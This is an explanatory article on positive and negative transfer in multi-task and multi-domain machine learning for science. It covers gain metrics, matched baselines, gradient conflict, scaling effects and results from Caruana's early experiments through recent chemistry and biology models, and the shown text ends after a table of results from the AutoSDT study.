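# Positive transfer from multi-domain training, and whether it pushes scientific AI toward generality

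## What does it mean for one domain to help another?

In machine learning, positive transfer is a gain on one task that comes from also training a model on other tasks or domains. A chemist who wants to predict whether molecules dissolve in water can train a model on solubility measurements alone, or she can add toxicity measurements, crystal structures, protein sequences or ordinary English text in the hope of improving the predictions. The added data sometimes helps and sometimes makes the predictions worse, which is called negative transfer. Fairly often, it improves predictions of one property and worsens predictions of another.

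A model here is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Small scientific models have a few million parameters, and the largest have a trillion. Training means feeding the model examples and repeatedly making small changes to the parameters so that the outputs move closer to the right answers. A task is a kind of question together with a way of scoring the answers, such as predicting a boiling point and measuring the error in degrees. A domain is the subject matter of the examples (small molecules, crystals, human DNA), and a modality is the form the data take (text, images, strings of letters, coordinates in space). Data from one domain can come in more than one modality. For example, the same molecule can be given to a model as a line of text or as a list of atoms with their positions.

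A specialist is a model trained for one task or domain, while a generalist is a single set of weights trained to serve several. One way to build a generalist is joint training, in which one model learns several tasks at once. *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (2020) analyses a simple model with a module shared by all the tasks and a separate output module for each. If such a model is trained to predict both toxicity and solubility, every toxicity example adjusts the shared module, which also feeds the solubility predictions, so the toxicity data change those predictions too. Whether the solubility predictions improve depends on how the tasks are related and on the model's capacity.

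In the other common route, the model trains first on broad data (pretraining) and then on data from the task of interest (fine-tuning). In *Zatom-1*, Morehead, Cretu and colleagues (2026) took this route with three-dimensional molecules and materials. Their model first learned to recover clean atomic structures from versions with random noise added, which requires no measured properties. They then froze those weights and trained a smaller set of new ones to predict properties such as electron energies.

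Joint training and pretraining may benefit different pairs of tasks. *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* (2019) found no statistically significant correlation (−0.12) between how well pairs of image tasks did when trained jointly and how well the same pairs did when trained one after the other.

### Measuring the gain

Call Jᵢ the jointly trained model's score on task i, and Sᵢ the score of a specialist trained on task i alone. The transfer gain is

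gᵢ = Jᵢ − Sᵢ

when a higher score is better. When the score is an error, and lower is better, the sign flips and gᵢ = Sᵢ − Jᵢ. Either way a positive number means that the other tasks helped and a negative number means that they hurt. The same subtraction works for pretraining, with the broadly pretrained model in place of the jointly trained one.

With many tasks, researchers usually want one summary number. Raw gains do not average sensibly, since one may be in percentage points and another in degrees, so the standard formula in *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020) first divides each gain by the specialist's score and then takes the mean over the T tasks:

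Δ = (1/T) × Σ (gᵢ / Sᵢ)

Here is an invented example with three chemistry tasks.

| Task | Specialist | Joint model | Gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility (accuracy) | 80% | 84% | +4 points | +5% |
| Toxicity (accuracy) | 70% | 77% | +7 points | +10% |
| Boiling point (average error) | 10.0 °C | 10.9 °C | −0.9 °C | −9% |

The average is (5 + 10 − 9) / 3, or +2%. A paper could truthfully report a positive average gain from joint training, but a reader who only needed boiling points would be worse off if she assumed the gain applied to her.

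The average also depends on whether each task is scored by accuracy or by error. If a model's accuracy rises from 99% to 99.5%, that is a relative gain of about 0.5% in accuracy but a 50% reduction in error, from 1% to 0.5%. A single task scored by error can therefore outweigh a dozen others in the average. When a paper reports per-task gains, they are a better guide than the average.

### What a matched comparison holds fixed

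The formula's usefulness depends on which specialist supplies Sᵢ. *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem for harm. People had loosely described negative transfer as other data having a bad effect on the learner, without specifying a baseline. The paper defines it by running one learning algorithm with and without the other domain's data and taking the difference in expected error. If the error is higher with the extra data, there is negative transfer. The paper rejects the best known method for the target task as a baseline, because a shortfall could then come from the difference in methods rather than the extra data. The same argument applies to gains, because a generalist that beats another team's method may simply be using a better method.

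A matched comparison keeps the architecture (the layout of the network), the number of parameters, the tuning effort and the target-task data the same on both sides, and varies only whether the model also trains on the other domains. Tuning means choosing settings by trial and error, such as the size of each adjustment to the parameters. *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* meets much of this standard by using the same core network for the specialist and the multi-task model and searching systematically over the settings of every model. *TabPFN-MT* (2026), which presents a model for tables of data, calculates average gain with the same formula, but its single-task baseline is a multilayer perceptron, a plain and much older type of network. A positive figure there combines the benefits of learning several tasks and of a newer design.

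Morehead and colleagues ran a nearly matched comparison. They pretrained the same 80-million-parameter model once on molecules only and once on molecules plus crystalline materials, then fine-tuned both versions to predict twelve properties of molecules. The version that had also trained on materials predicted nine of them more accurately. Its error on the energy of the highest occupied electron orbital was 34 thousandths of an electronvolt, compared with 36 for the other version. Its predictions of three other energies were slightly worse, by amounts close to the variation between runs. The averaging formula gives a gain of about 4% across all twelve properties.

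That is modest positive transfer. Positive transfer and beating specialists are separate findings, and either can occur without the other. Here, transfer did not make the joint model the best available. Its error on the orbital energy was 34, compared with 14 for the strongest specialist in the same table, which its developers had tuned heavily for this kind of task.

The results of the same experiment also depended heavily on settings. Morehead and colleagues tried feeding the property predictor from a layer three-quarters of the way up the shared network instead of from the top. Predictions of the three energies, which had been worse than with training on molecules alone, became better. Predictions of the dipole moment, which had been a tenth better, became a quarter worse. A team that tried several settings for its generalist model but only one for its specialist could produce a spurious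 gain of this size without meaning to.

Whether joint training appears to help can depend on what counts as "the same size". In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, a network trained on four tasks did about 11% worse in total than four single-task networks that each used as much computing as the joint one. When the single-task networks were shrunk so that their combined computing matched the joint network's, joint networks with three or more tasks did better on average. Both comparisons are legitimate. The first tests for transfer proper, meaning whether the other tasks improve a model of a given size, while the second addresses how best to use a limited amount of computing.

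Whether one domain appears to help another can also depend on the baseline. *Self-Conditioned Denoising for Atomistic Representation Learning* (2026) reports pretraining runs on small molecules, crystals and proteins. Compared with no pretraining, every source of data helped every task. A model pretrained on the pooled data had the best average across domains, but on any given domain it did not beat a copy pretrained on that domain alone. The paper attributes this shortfall to the model's small size, ten million parameters, but leaves the question open for further study.

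When training a full specialist is impractical, researchers often use an ablation instead, an experiment that removes one ingredient, such as a dataset, to measure what it contributed. In *Speaking the Language of Science*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with LOGOS, a model that writes molecules, proteins, reactions and materials as strings in one shared notation. They tested how well it designed small molecules to bind to a given pocket on a protein, using an estimate of binding strength in which lower is better. The one-billion-parameter model scored −7.64. Without any of its data on binding sites and on proteins paired with the molecules they bind, it scored only −3.57, which is unsurprising because those data include examples in the same form as the test. A more informative ablation removed only the sequences that translate a pocket's amino acids into chemical notation. These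 contain no binding molecules, but removing them still worsened the score from −7.64 to −6.25.

### Why beating a published specialist is weak evidence

Much of the evidence that reaches a general audience comes from looser comparisons between finished systems, and it points in both directions. On *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a test of reasoning about experiments from images and context, 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3% and four science-specialised ones averaged 25.0%. *S1-Omni* (2026) reports that its science-specialised model won 95.5% of its comparisons with OpenAI's GPT models and 83.3% of those with Google's Gemini models, on tasks such as predicting material properties and protein structures. Many of those tasks require coordinates, molecular graphs or calibrated numbers, and S1-Omni has dedicated output modules for them. Neither result is much evidence about transfer,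 because the systems differ in nearly everything and no one trained a copy of the winning model without its other domains.

*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), a technical report from Shanghai AI Laboratory on a trillion-parameter generalist model, looks like a closer case. It compares the model with a biology specialist that learned from the same underlying biological data. On 21 tasks involving DNA, RNA and proteins, the generalist averages 52.45 and the specialist 39.24. The report presents this as strong evidence that general and specialised abilities reinforce each other.

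The comparison between the generalist and the specialist is weaker evidence than that. He, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Biology-Instructions*, built the specialist on a language model with 8 billion parameters, so the generalist is over a hundred times larger, though it uses only about 22 billion parameters at any one step. The Intern-S1-Pro team also reworded the training data to read more fluently. The specialist is only loosely a specialist, because it trained jointly on those 21 tasks and started from a model that had already learned from general text. Since both models learned from general text, the difference between their scores cannot show what general text contributes. The results also varied widely across tasks. Two protein tasks account for nearly half of the total gain, and on one of them, predicting fluorescence, the specialist scored 2.57 out of 100, which suggests that it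 had barely learned the task. The generalist did worse than the specialist on four of the 21 tasks, in one case by almost 29 points.

An advantage in tuning is harder to see than an advantage in size. *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (2024) examines large pretrained models in genomics, satellite imaging and time-series forecasting, and finds that they had not yet surpassed ordinary models trained directly on the target task, once the ordinary models were carefully tuned. In forecasting, a classical statistical method needed only to use data from further back in time and be fitted on modern hardware to outperform every open-source pretrained model. The problem extends beyond transfer research. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024), a review centred on 76 articles about equations of fluid flow, concludes that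 weak comparison methods made results look too good and that negative results tended to go unreported.

Information about the test questions can also leak into training. A broad model is more exposed to this leakage than a narrow one because its developers train it on more data and cannot check all of it. Leakage can also happen slowly. *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (2024) points out that researchers who repeatedly use the same test set can end up with a model fitted to its quirks. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) advises readers to treat results in fields affected by leakage as tentative. The same caution seems right for any reported win by a generalist model that was not compared with a matched specialist.

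### Three degrees of breadth

"Multi-domain" can describe three very different levels of breadth. Within-field breadth means training on several datasets, species or kinds of measurement from one science. *Cross-species regulatory sequence activity prediction*, for example, trained a network on 6,956 sets of measurements along the human and mouse genomes. The network predicted activity on unseen DNA more accurately than networks trained on one species. Cross-science breadth means training one model on data from different sciences, as Morehead and colleagues did with molecules and materials, although these are arguably neighbouring areas of chemistry. Open-ended breadth also includes general text, images or actions. Intern-S1-Pro, for example, was trained on scientific data, ordinary language, pictures and tasks that involve using software.

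A gain at one degree is not evidence of a gain at the next, because each step brings in data less like the target. For example, success with human and mouse DNA, which are both mammalian, is little evidence that human and maize DNA would work as well. Transfer can fail even within a field. *GENEB* (2026), a comparison of DNA models, reports that pretraining on human DNA transferred negatively to plant tasks, and that larger models did not make up for the mismatch. It compares separately built models, so it is less controlled than a matched comparison.

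Li and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on two degrees of breadth within one project. When they fine-tuned LOGOS on four tasks together, spanning chemical reactions, protein binding sites, molecule design and materials, it did better on all four than when they fine-tuned it on each task separately. Breadth across sciences therefore helped, at least at the fine-tuning stage. They then mixed general text into the pretraining data, and molecule design got steadily worse as the share of text grew, at all three model sizes they tried. Earlier training on general text did help, though. A model that started from the weights of an existing language model designed better molecules than one that started from random weights, with binding scores of −7.43 and −6.91 respectively (lower is better). Li and colleagues think that, in models this small, keeping broad language ability uses capacity that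 the scientific data need. A trillion-parameter model might not have the same shortage of capacity, and the Intern-S1-Pro team argues for scale partly on those grounds. Even so, the team marked scientific and general data with different instructions so that they would interfere less.

These distinctions matter for whether society could get the scientific benefits of AI from narrow systems alone. If a model gains only from data within its own field, it gives up little accuracy by staying narrow. But if data from other sciences and open-ended sources also improves it, every developer who wants the best chemistry model has a reason to build something closer to general-purpose AI. An essay published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences already calls for a single generalist model across the sciences, arguing that nature isn't divided into disciplines.

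## Why can learning one task help or harm another?

Joint training usually adjusts the shared weights to lower the sum of the tasks' losses, where a loss measures how wrong the model's outputs are on a task. The resulting weights suit the tasks in combination, so they can be better or worse for any one task than weights trained only on that task's data.

### Where the gains come from

Shared features are the best understood source of gain. A feature is an intermediate quantity that a network computes from its input, such as whether a molecule carries an electric charge. Charge affects both solubility and toxicity, so measurements of either property can help the network learn to detect charge. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) gives the example of handwriting, where a first stage that undoes small rotations and shifts makes every character easier to recognise.

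Baxter also worked out how much data such sharing can save. Suppose that a network has W weights in its shared feature-computing part, which outputs k features, and that each of n related tasks has its own small output module with about k weights. For the average test error to stay close to the average training error, the number of examples needed per task grows at most in proportion to

k + W/n

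Each task requires the full k for learning its own output weights, while the W required for learning the shared features is divided among all the tasks. The following invented example uses W = 100,000, k = 100 and a constant of proportionality of 1.

| Tasks trained together | Examples per task | Examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,100 | 100,100 |
| 10 | 10,100 | 101,000 |
| 100 | 1,100 | 110,000 |
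| 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 |

Training a hundred tasks separately would take about ten million examples, while training them together would take 110,000. As more tasks are added, the saving per task levels off because each task still needs at least k examples. If there are no shared features to learn (W = 0), joint training needs as many examples as separate training.

This is an upper bound, though Baxter also proved a lower bound of the same form for networks with yes/no outputs. The upper bound applies to the average over tasks, so a model can still do badly on an individual task. It also limits only the gap between training and test error, not the error itself. If solubility and toxicity shared no useful features, a joint model with few features would fit its training data poorly, and the theorem would still hold.

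Other tasks can also bring more varied inputs. A solubility dataset might contain mostly drug-like molecules, while the toxicity data include pesticides and dyes, which help the shared features work on a wider range of molecules. But varied inputs can also hurt. *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* simulated two tasks with nearly identical solutions whose inputs varied along different directions. Joint training harmed the target task when the other task had few examples and helped once it had many.

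Training on a second task also regularises a model, meaning that it discourages the model from fitting noise. A large network trained on a few hundred solubility measurements can memorise the laboratory's errors along with the chemistry. Features that only reproduce those errors don't help predict toxicity, so a network that must use the same features for both tasks is less likely to learn them.

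Finally, extra labels on the same inputs can help a network learn features it would otherwise miss. In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, one of five image tasks was to predict which way each visible surface faces. In a network of about 4 million parameters, adding this task improved each of the other four by 1% to 12%, compared with half-size networks trained on one task. The predictions of surface direction got worse with every partner task, sometimes slightly and sometimes considerably. An auxiliary task can therefore be worth including even if its own predictions aren't needed.

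### Where the harm comes from

Two tasks can have contradictory labels without harming each other. If their answers are exactly opposite, they need the same features, and each task's output module can apply the appropriate sign. Tasks harm each other when they need different features and the shared part of the network cannot supply both.

*Characterization of Transfer Using Multi-task Learning Curves* (Millinghoffer, Bolgár and Antal, 2026) restates a 2010 theorem that covers both gain and harm. Under the theorem, the error on a target task is at most the lowest achievable error plus two terms. The first shrinks as the total number of examples across all tasks grows. The second measures how badly even the best single function would do on the target and each of the other tasks at once, and more data does not reduce it. Pooling data from unrelated tasks therefore lowers the first term but raises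 the second.

Even related tasks can interfere if their losses differ in scale. Suppose a model predicts boiling points with a typical error of 10 °C and is trained on squared error. That task contributes about 100 to the total loss, while a yes/no toxicity task typically contributes less than 1. Training will favour changes that improve boiling-point predictions even if they make toxicity predictions much worse. Unequal dataset sizes have a similar effect. If 99% of the examples concern boiling points and developers sample every example equally often, most updates will come from that task. Developers can give the smaller task more weight, but they have to choose how much.

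### Two tasks pulling on the same weights

The conflict is easiest to see in a single training step. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. The step subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, which moves them in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

Take two shared weights and two tasks, A and B, with these gradients:

g_A = (4, 0) and g_B = (−1, 1)

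For example, the gradients for two shared weights might be (4, 0) for task A and (−1, 1) for task B. Task A's loss falls if the first weight decreases, while task B's loss falls if the first weight increases and the second decreases. The dot product, which multiplies the gradients entry by entry and adds the results, measures this conflict. Here it is 4 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −4. A negative dot product means that the gradients point more than 90 degrees apart, so a small gradient descent step on one task increases the other's loss.

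Ordinary joint training adds the gradients to get (3, 1). With a step size of 0.01, task A's loss falls by about 0.12 and task B's rises by about 0.02, because task A's larger gradient outweighs task B's in the sum.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed removing the part of each gradient that opposes the other. When two gradients conflict, their method replaces the first with

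g_A − (g_A · g_B / |g_B|²) g_B

where the dot is the product just calculated and |g_B|² is the squared length of g_B, here 2. The method treats the second gradient in the same way, using the original g_A. In the example:

- A's gradient becomes (4, 0) + 2 × (−1, 1) = (2, 2).
- B's gradient becomes (−1, 1) + ¼ × (4, 0) = (0, 1).

Their sum is (2, 3). The table gives the approximate change in each loss for a step of 0.01.

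| Gradient used | A's loss | B's loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | −0.16 | +0.04 | −0.12 |
| B alone | +0.04 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Both, added | −0.12 | +0.02 | −0.10 |
| Both, after surgery | −0.08 | −0.01 | −0.09 |

Surgery lets both tasks improve, but the combined loss falls slightly less than with plain addition. Yu and colleagues therefore do not regard conflict as harmful in itself. They argue that it does damage when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss is sharply curved, so that the slopes change a lot within one step. The table's straight-line estimates then overestimate the improvement in the dominant task and underestimate the harm to the other. In tests on two simulated robot tasks, Yu and colleagues found these conditions early in training, before the model had made progress on the second task.

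If two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, gradient surgery reduces both to zero and training stalls, although random variation between batches of examples makes this unlikely. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) also points out that surgery has no clear objective at each step, which makes it hard to analyse in general. Researchers have since disputed how much such methods help in practice.

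### Why transfer can run one way only

In the table, each task's step raises the other's loss by 0.04. Task A's loss still falls by 0.12 overall, because its own step lowers it by 0.16. Task B's own step lowers its loss by only 0.02, so its loss rises by 0.02 overall. Differences in data and features add to this imbalance. Training on a task with a million examples can produce features that help a task with a hundred, while the smaller task contributes almost nothing to the larger one.

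In an extreme case from the image experiments, learning surface directions improved a larger network's detection of keypoints (distinctive spots in an image) by 89%, but learning keypoints made its predictions of surface direction 10% worse. The network had 16.5 million parameters.

Languages show the pattern on a larger scale. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) scored how much training on one language helps or hinders learning another, for pairs drawn from 38 languages. Across all pairs, the correlation between the effects in the two directions was −0.11, which is effectively none. Pairs from the same family with the same script, such as French and Spanish, however, affected each other about equally. The study measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the others from related signals, so the exact correlation is uncertain. Still, a finding that protein data improve a chemistry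 model would be poor evidence that chemistry data improve a protein model.

Gradients can partly predict transfer, without developers having to train every combination of tasks. Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka (2026), in *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning*, measured how well one task's updates align with another's gradient. They divided the result by the second task's loss, so the score for the first task's effect on the second can differ from the score for the reverse. On four datasets, including one of molecules, the scores correlated with the measured gains at between 0.32 and 0.47, which beat two earlier methods but leaves most of the variation unexplained. A gradient only describes how one step affects the training loss, not the error on new examples at the end of training, which is what matters for transfer.

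### Why the size of the model matters

Two tasks that interfere with each other in a small network can help each other in a larger one. In the small network, features for one task may displace features that the other needs. The larger network has room for both, and the tasks can still share features that are useful to both.

In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, training edge detection together with segmentation (labelling each part of an image by the kind of object it shows) made edge detection 35% worse in the 4-million-parameter network but 28% better in the 16.5-million-parameter one. Averaged over all pairs of the five tasks, joint training led to a 1% loss in the smaller network and a 14% gain in the larger one. How well a pair worked in the smaller network barely predicted how well it worked in the larger one.

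The size of these swings may be misleading. The baselines were half-size specialists, so part of a gain could come from the joint network's extra size. Edge detection improved by at least 25% with every partner in the larger network, which could mean that its specialist had trained badly, since the researchers did not search for good training settings.

Whether tasks help or harm each other depends partly on the size of the part of the model they share. *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* analyses linear models whose shared part outputs r numbers. Each task needs only one suitable number, so if r is at least the number of tasks, each can have its own. The best joint model is then identical to a set of specialists, each trained on one task, and joint training neither helps nor harms. With a smaller r, the tasks have to share numbers, which can help or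 harm them. In an experiment on six text-classification tasks, the joint model did best with a shared layer of size 100, although the best specialists' layers added up to 1,205. Its average accuracy was 85.1%, against 82.6% for the specialists, but it did worse than them on two of the six tasks.

Large neural networks do not seem to separate their tasks this neatly, and the paper does not settle how its result fits with theories of very large models. I could only speculate about that, but the measured trend in language models is clearer.

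Longpre and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss to models with between 10 million and 8 billion parameters, with one term for limited model size and one for limited data. With K languages, the formula multiplies the first term by K^0.11 and the second by K^−0.04. Going from 10 languages to 40 therefore raises the model-size term by about 16% and lowers the data term by about 5%. To keep performance constant, a developer would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much data in total, which is 32% less data per language. Baxter's bound describes this kind of saving, but here it requires a larger model. The larger model nearly cancels the saving in compute, because training takes 3.8 times as much compute, while training four separate models would take four times as much as training one.

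*Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023) makes a similar argument about different kinds of data, such as speech and text. It calls negative transfer between them "competition", positive transfer "synergy", and the point where the two balance the "competition barrier". The researchers used a formula to predict where the barrier would lie for speech and text, then trained a model that crossed it. This result supports the formula, but only for one pair. As *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) notes, the formula treats synergy as a constant. It also assumes that competition fades with scale, and a crossing point follows from that assumption wherever the constant is favourable.

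### Measuring transfer as the data grow

A comparison at one dataset size cannot distinguish between two kinds of benefit. Other tasks may help a model learn faster, in which case a specialist could catch up with more data of its own. Or they may raise the level at which performance stops improving, in which case it could not. Millinghoffer and colleagues separate the two by fitting a learning curve, which relates a model's score to the number of training examples n:

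score = c − exp(b − a·n)

Here c is the ceiling that the score approaches, a is the speed of approach, and b sets the starting point. To measure transfer, they add the number of examples m from all the other tasks:

score = c − exp(b − a·n − a′·m)

The ratio of a′ to a is how much a measurement on another task helps, relative to one on the target task. If a is 0.01 and a′ is 0.0001, a hundred measurements on other tasks help as much as one on the target. Another term separates the effect of one particular task from that of the rest.

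Millinghoffer and colleagues applied this to predicting which of about 50,000 compounds act on which of 244 proteins, treating each protein as a task. They had measurements for only about 2% of the possible pairs. Joint training improved the ranking of active above inactive compounds for 137 proteins. It improved results for 94 proteins on a second measure that puts more emphasis on finding the active compounds. These counts come from a separate significance test for each protein, so some of the improvements are probably due to chance.

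The improvements correlated with higher ceilings (about 0.5) but barely with learning speed. This suggests that more data on the target protein would not provide the same benefit. The evidence is indirect, however, because the ceiling is extrapolated from the same scores that show the improvement, so some correlation is expected.

The method also takes a lot of compute, because it requires training models repeatedly on different amounts of data. Gradient-based scores take less compute, but they were a poor substitute here. Their correlations with the curve-based measures of pairwise transfer were mostly below 0.07 and never above 0.26.

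In languages, the benefit looks more like a head start. Longpre and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models on a single language, starting some from scratch and others from a multilingual model. The models with the multilingual start did better at first, but those trained from scratch overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), depending on the language.

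## What has multitask research found since the 1990s?

Early experiments used networks small enough to retrain dozens of times, so their comparisons are often cleaner than those made with today's models. *Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) compared networks that predicted one quantity with networks that also predicted related quantities from the same inputs.

### Extra outputs on small networks

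Caruana's main medical example was identifying pneumonia patients at low enough risk for doctors to treat them at home. He had records from 78 hospitals for 14,199 patients, 10.9% of whom had died. For most patients, the records held 30 basic measurements, such as age and pulse, and 35 laboratory results that doctors usually get only after admitting someone. A program that helps decide whom to admit can't use those results as inputs, so Caruana trained his network to predict them from the basic measurements while it learned to rank patients by risk. Anyone using the network could ignore the extra predictions.

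He measured error as the death rate among the patients whom the network ranked safest. In the safest half, the rate was 3.86% for networks trained on risk alone and 3.64% for networks with the extra outputs, averaged over ten runs each. That is a difference of 11 deaths per 5,000 patients. The error fell by 6–12% at every cut-off he tried, but the improvement was statistically significant only for the safest 30%, 40% and 50%. An earlier paper by Caruana, Baluja and Mitchell reports a much larger improvement on pneumonia risk, 10–50%, but that figure combines the effects of the extra outputs and a new way of learning to rank patients. The ranking method alone accounts for 10–40%.

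Caruana shuffled the laboratory results among the patients to check that the results themselves were responsible. This kept the number of extra outputs and their range of values the same, but removed their information about each patient. The benefit disappeared, as it did when he ran the same check on two sets of images, one of simulated roads and one of doors photographed by a robot. This is strong evidence that the networks were learning from the content of the extra tasks, not just benefiting from added noise.

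In the road experiment, the main task was to choose a steering direction, and the eight extra tasks included locating the edges and centre of the road. The network trained on all nine tasks had a steering error 16% lower than that of the best single-task network, though both used the same images. Performance improved significantly on six of the nine tasks and did not get significantly worse on any.

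Other experiments had mixed results. When Caruana gave the pneumonia network an extra output that predicted death directly, the error fell by 11% for the safest tenth of patients but rose by about 2% for the safest half, which could be due to chance. He also trained a network to predict what a robot would sense after moving 1, 2, 4 or 8 metres. Joint training reduced the error by 11% at 8 metres and may have increased it slightly at 1 metre. He suggested that hard tasks may gain most because they have the most room to improve.

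Caruana recommended training on many tasks but optimising for one at a time, letting the others get worse if necessary. A chemist who followed this advice might train a model on a dozen kinds of measurement and end up with one that is only good at predicting solubility. Positive transfer is therefore a reason to train on broad data, but not necessarily to want a model with broad abilities.

Researchers paid more attention to harm from transfer in the following decade. In the workshop paper *To Transfer or Not To Transfer* (2005), Rosenstein, Marx and colleagues tried to predict whether a person would accept a meeting invitation. They had 3,966 decisions by 21 people, eight from a military exercise and 13 from universities. For each test, they combined 2 to 32 decisions by one person with all the decisions by another. The added data helped if the two people were similar and hurt if they were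 too different. Both effects shrank as the researchers used more of the first person's own decisions.

Their method built a separate model for each person and adjusted how strongly to pull the two models together. It almost always did at least as well as pooling the data. For many pairs of people, it still did worse than no transfer, because there were too few examples to show reliably that the two people differed.

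### One network for images, speech and text

Those experiments used only one kind of data. In *One Model To Learn Them All*, Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues (2017) trained a single network, MultiModel, on eight tasks: classifying images, captioning images, recognising speech, parsing English sentences and translating in four directions. Small input and output modules converted each kind of data to and from a common format, and all the tasks shared the rest of the network. The table compares MultiModel's accuracy on four tasks with that of networks trained on each task alone.

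| Task | Trained alone | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 67% | 66% |
| English-to-German translation | 71% | 72% |
| Speech recognition | 23% | 41% |
| Sentence parsing | 97% | 98% |

Joint training improved results on tasks with little data and hardly changed them on tasks with plenty. A gain of one percentage point in parsing matters more than it seems, because the score counts individual symbols and a single wrong symbol makes the whole sentence's parse wrong. The network parsed 11.7% of sentences perfectly when trained on parsing alone and 14.5% when trained on all the tasks together. Training on just parsing and image classification gave 12.7%, although labelled photographs contain no grammar. Kaiser and colleagues conjectured that the two tasks use some of the same basic computations.

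The joint and single-task models weren't matched for size. MultiModel is partly a mixture of experts, a network with several sub-networks and a router that chooses among them. The joint model had 240 experts in each such layer, while the single-task models had 60. That is only 30 per task, but speech recognition could use more than its share, so its improvement could come partly from extra capacity. The joint model was also well short of the best specialist models of its day, scoring 21.2 on English-to-German translation, compared with 26.0 for the best specialist.

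*Multi-Task Deep Learning for Legal Document Translation, Summarization and Multi-Label Classification* (2018) applied the same design to legal texts. A light version did better when trained on one task than on several, which the paper attributes to limited capacity. More recent results with mixed modalities favor multitask models. *TMT* (2024) compared one model that converts between speech, images and text in all six directions with six models that each handle one direction. All were trained on the same two image collections for 300,000 steps. The joint model did better in five directions and slightly worse at turning text into images.

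### Choosing which tasks to combine

A developer would like to know before training which tasks will help and which will hurt. In *Taskonomy*, Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2018) tried to map these relationships among 26 visual tasks. They assembled 4 million indoor images from about 600 buildings, each labeled for every task, so that differences between datasets couldn't distort the results.

In the 2018 paper "Taskonomy", researchers first trained a specialist model for each task. They then froze each specialist's feature-extracting layers and trained a small new module to perform a different task from those features, using 8 to 120 times less data than the specialists needed. If the module did well, the first task had produced features that the second could easily use. Finally, the researchers used an optimisation program to choose which tasks to train in full and which to learn by transfer.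 For a set of ten tasks, this plan needed about two-thirds fewer labels than training each task independently, with nearly the same performance.

One surprise in the map was that features learned for surface directions transferred better to depth than the reverse. Depth had seemed likely to be the more useful starting point, because surface directions can be calculated from it by taking derivatives.

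Transfer from one finished model to another was a poor guide to joint training. *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* studied joint training by training a network on each possible combination of five tasks from the same images. A small network that learned all five did 19% worse than five single-task networks of the same size, compared with 11% worse for four tasks.

The best arrangement was often between one network shared by all five tasks and five single-task networks. With enough computing for two and a half networks, the paper's method selected three. One learned segmentation, depth and surface directions, and another learned keypoints, edges and surface directions. A third, smaller network learned only surface directions and supplied the final predictions for that task. The other two were trained on surface directions only because this improved their other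 outputs. This arrangement beat both a single large network and five small single-task networks.

In the same study, when only 5% of the images were used, most tasks got worse when paired with another, which contradicts the common belief that joint training helps most when data are scarce. One possible reason is that every task used the same images, so a second task added labels but no new pictures. In MultiModel, by contrast, parsing could benefit from the large amount of text in the translation data. Shared inputs can't be the whole explanation, though, since Caruana's extra tasks also used the same inputs and did help.

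### Adding languages and balancing tasks

The number of tasks matters, as well as which tasks they are. In multilingual models, adding languages can help at first and then hurt. Longpre and colleagues fitted a formula in which, if data and model size are fixed, adding a language helps only while the loss from limited data is more than about 2.75 times the loss from limited model size. This threshold is the ratio of two exponents in the formula, 0.11 and 0.04.

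Suppose the model-size part starts at 0.1 and the data part at 0.4. Their sum falls from 0.500 with one language to 0.494 with twelve, then rises to 0.499 with a hundred. A larger model starts with a smaller model-size part, so it can take on more languages before the sum starts to rise.

Some of the harm from joint training may come from poor tuning rather than a real conflict between tasks. Caruana reported that joint training often hurt performance if he stopped it at the wrong moment, because a network learns tasks at different speeds and may start to memorise the examples for one while still improving on another. To address this, he saved a copy of the network when its performance on each task was at its best, and he slowed learning on the tasks that were ahead.

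Researchers have since developed more elaborate remedies, including rules that reweight the losses during training and methods such as gradient surgery. The evidence for the reweighting rules is weak. *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* cites two comparisons, from 2019 and 2020, in which the rules performed similarly and none clearly beat weighting every task equally. Critics of gradient surgery similarly argue that a plain weighted sum of the losses would do as well if researchers tuned it as carefully. Beating an untuned sum is weak evidence for a special optimiser, for the same reason that beating an untuned specialist is weak evidence for a generalist model.

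### Language models trained on several sciences

Recent experiments usually start from a language model already trained on a huge range of text. They test whether adding data from a second science in the later stages of training helps, which is a narrower question than whether breadth helps at all.

In *AutoSDT*, Li, Moussa and colleagues (2025) collected 5,404 programming tasks from the code of research projects in four disciplines. They fine-tuned copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on tasks from either one discipline or all four, then tested them on data-analysis problems. The table gives the share of problems each copy solved in at least one of three attempts.

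| Test problems | Trained on that discipline | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Bioinformatics | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Computational chemistry | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Geographic information science | 3.7% | 14.8% |
| Psychology and neuroscience | 7.1% | 7.1% |

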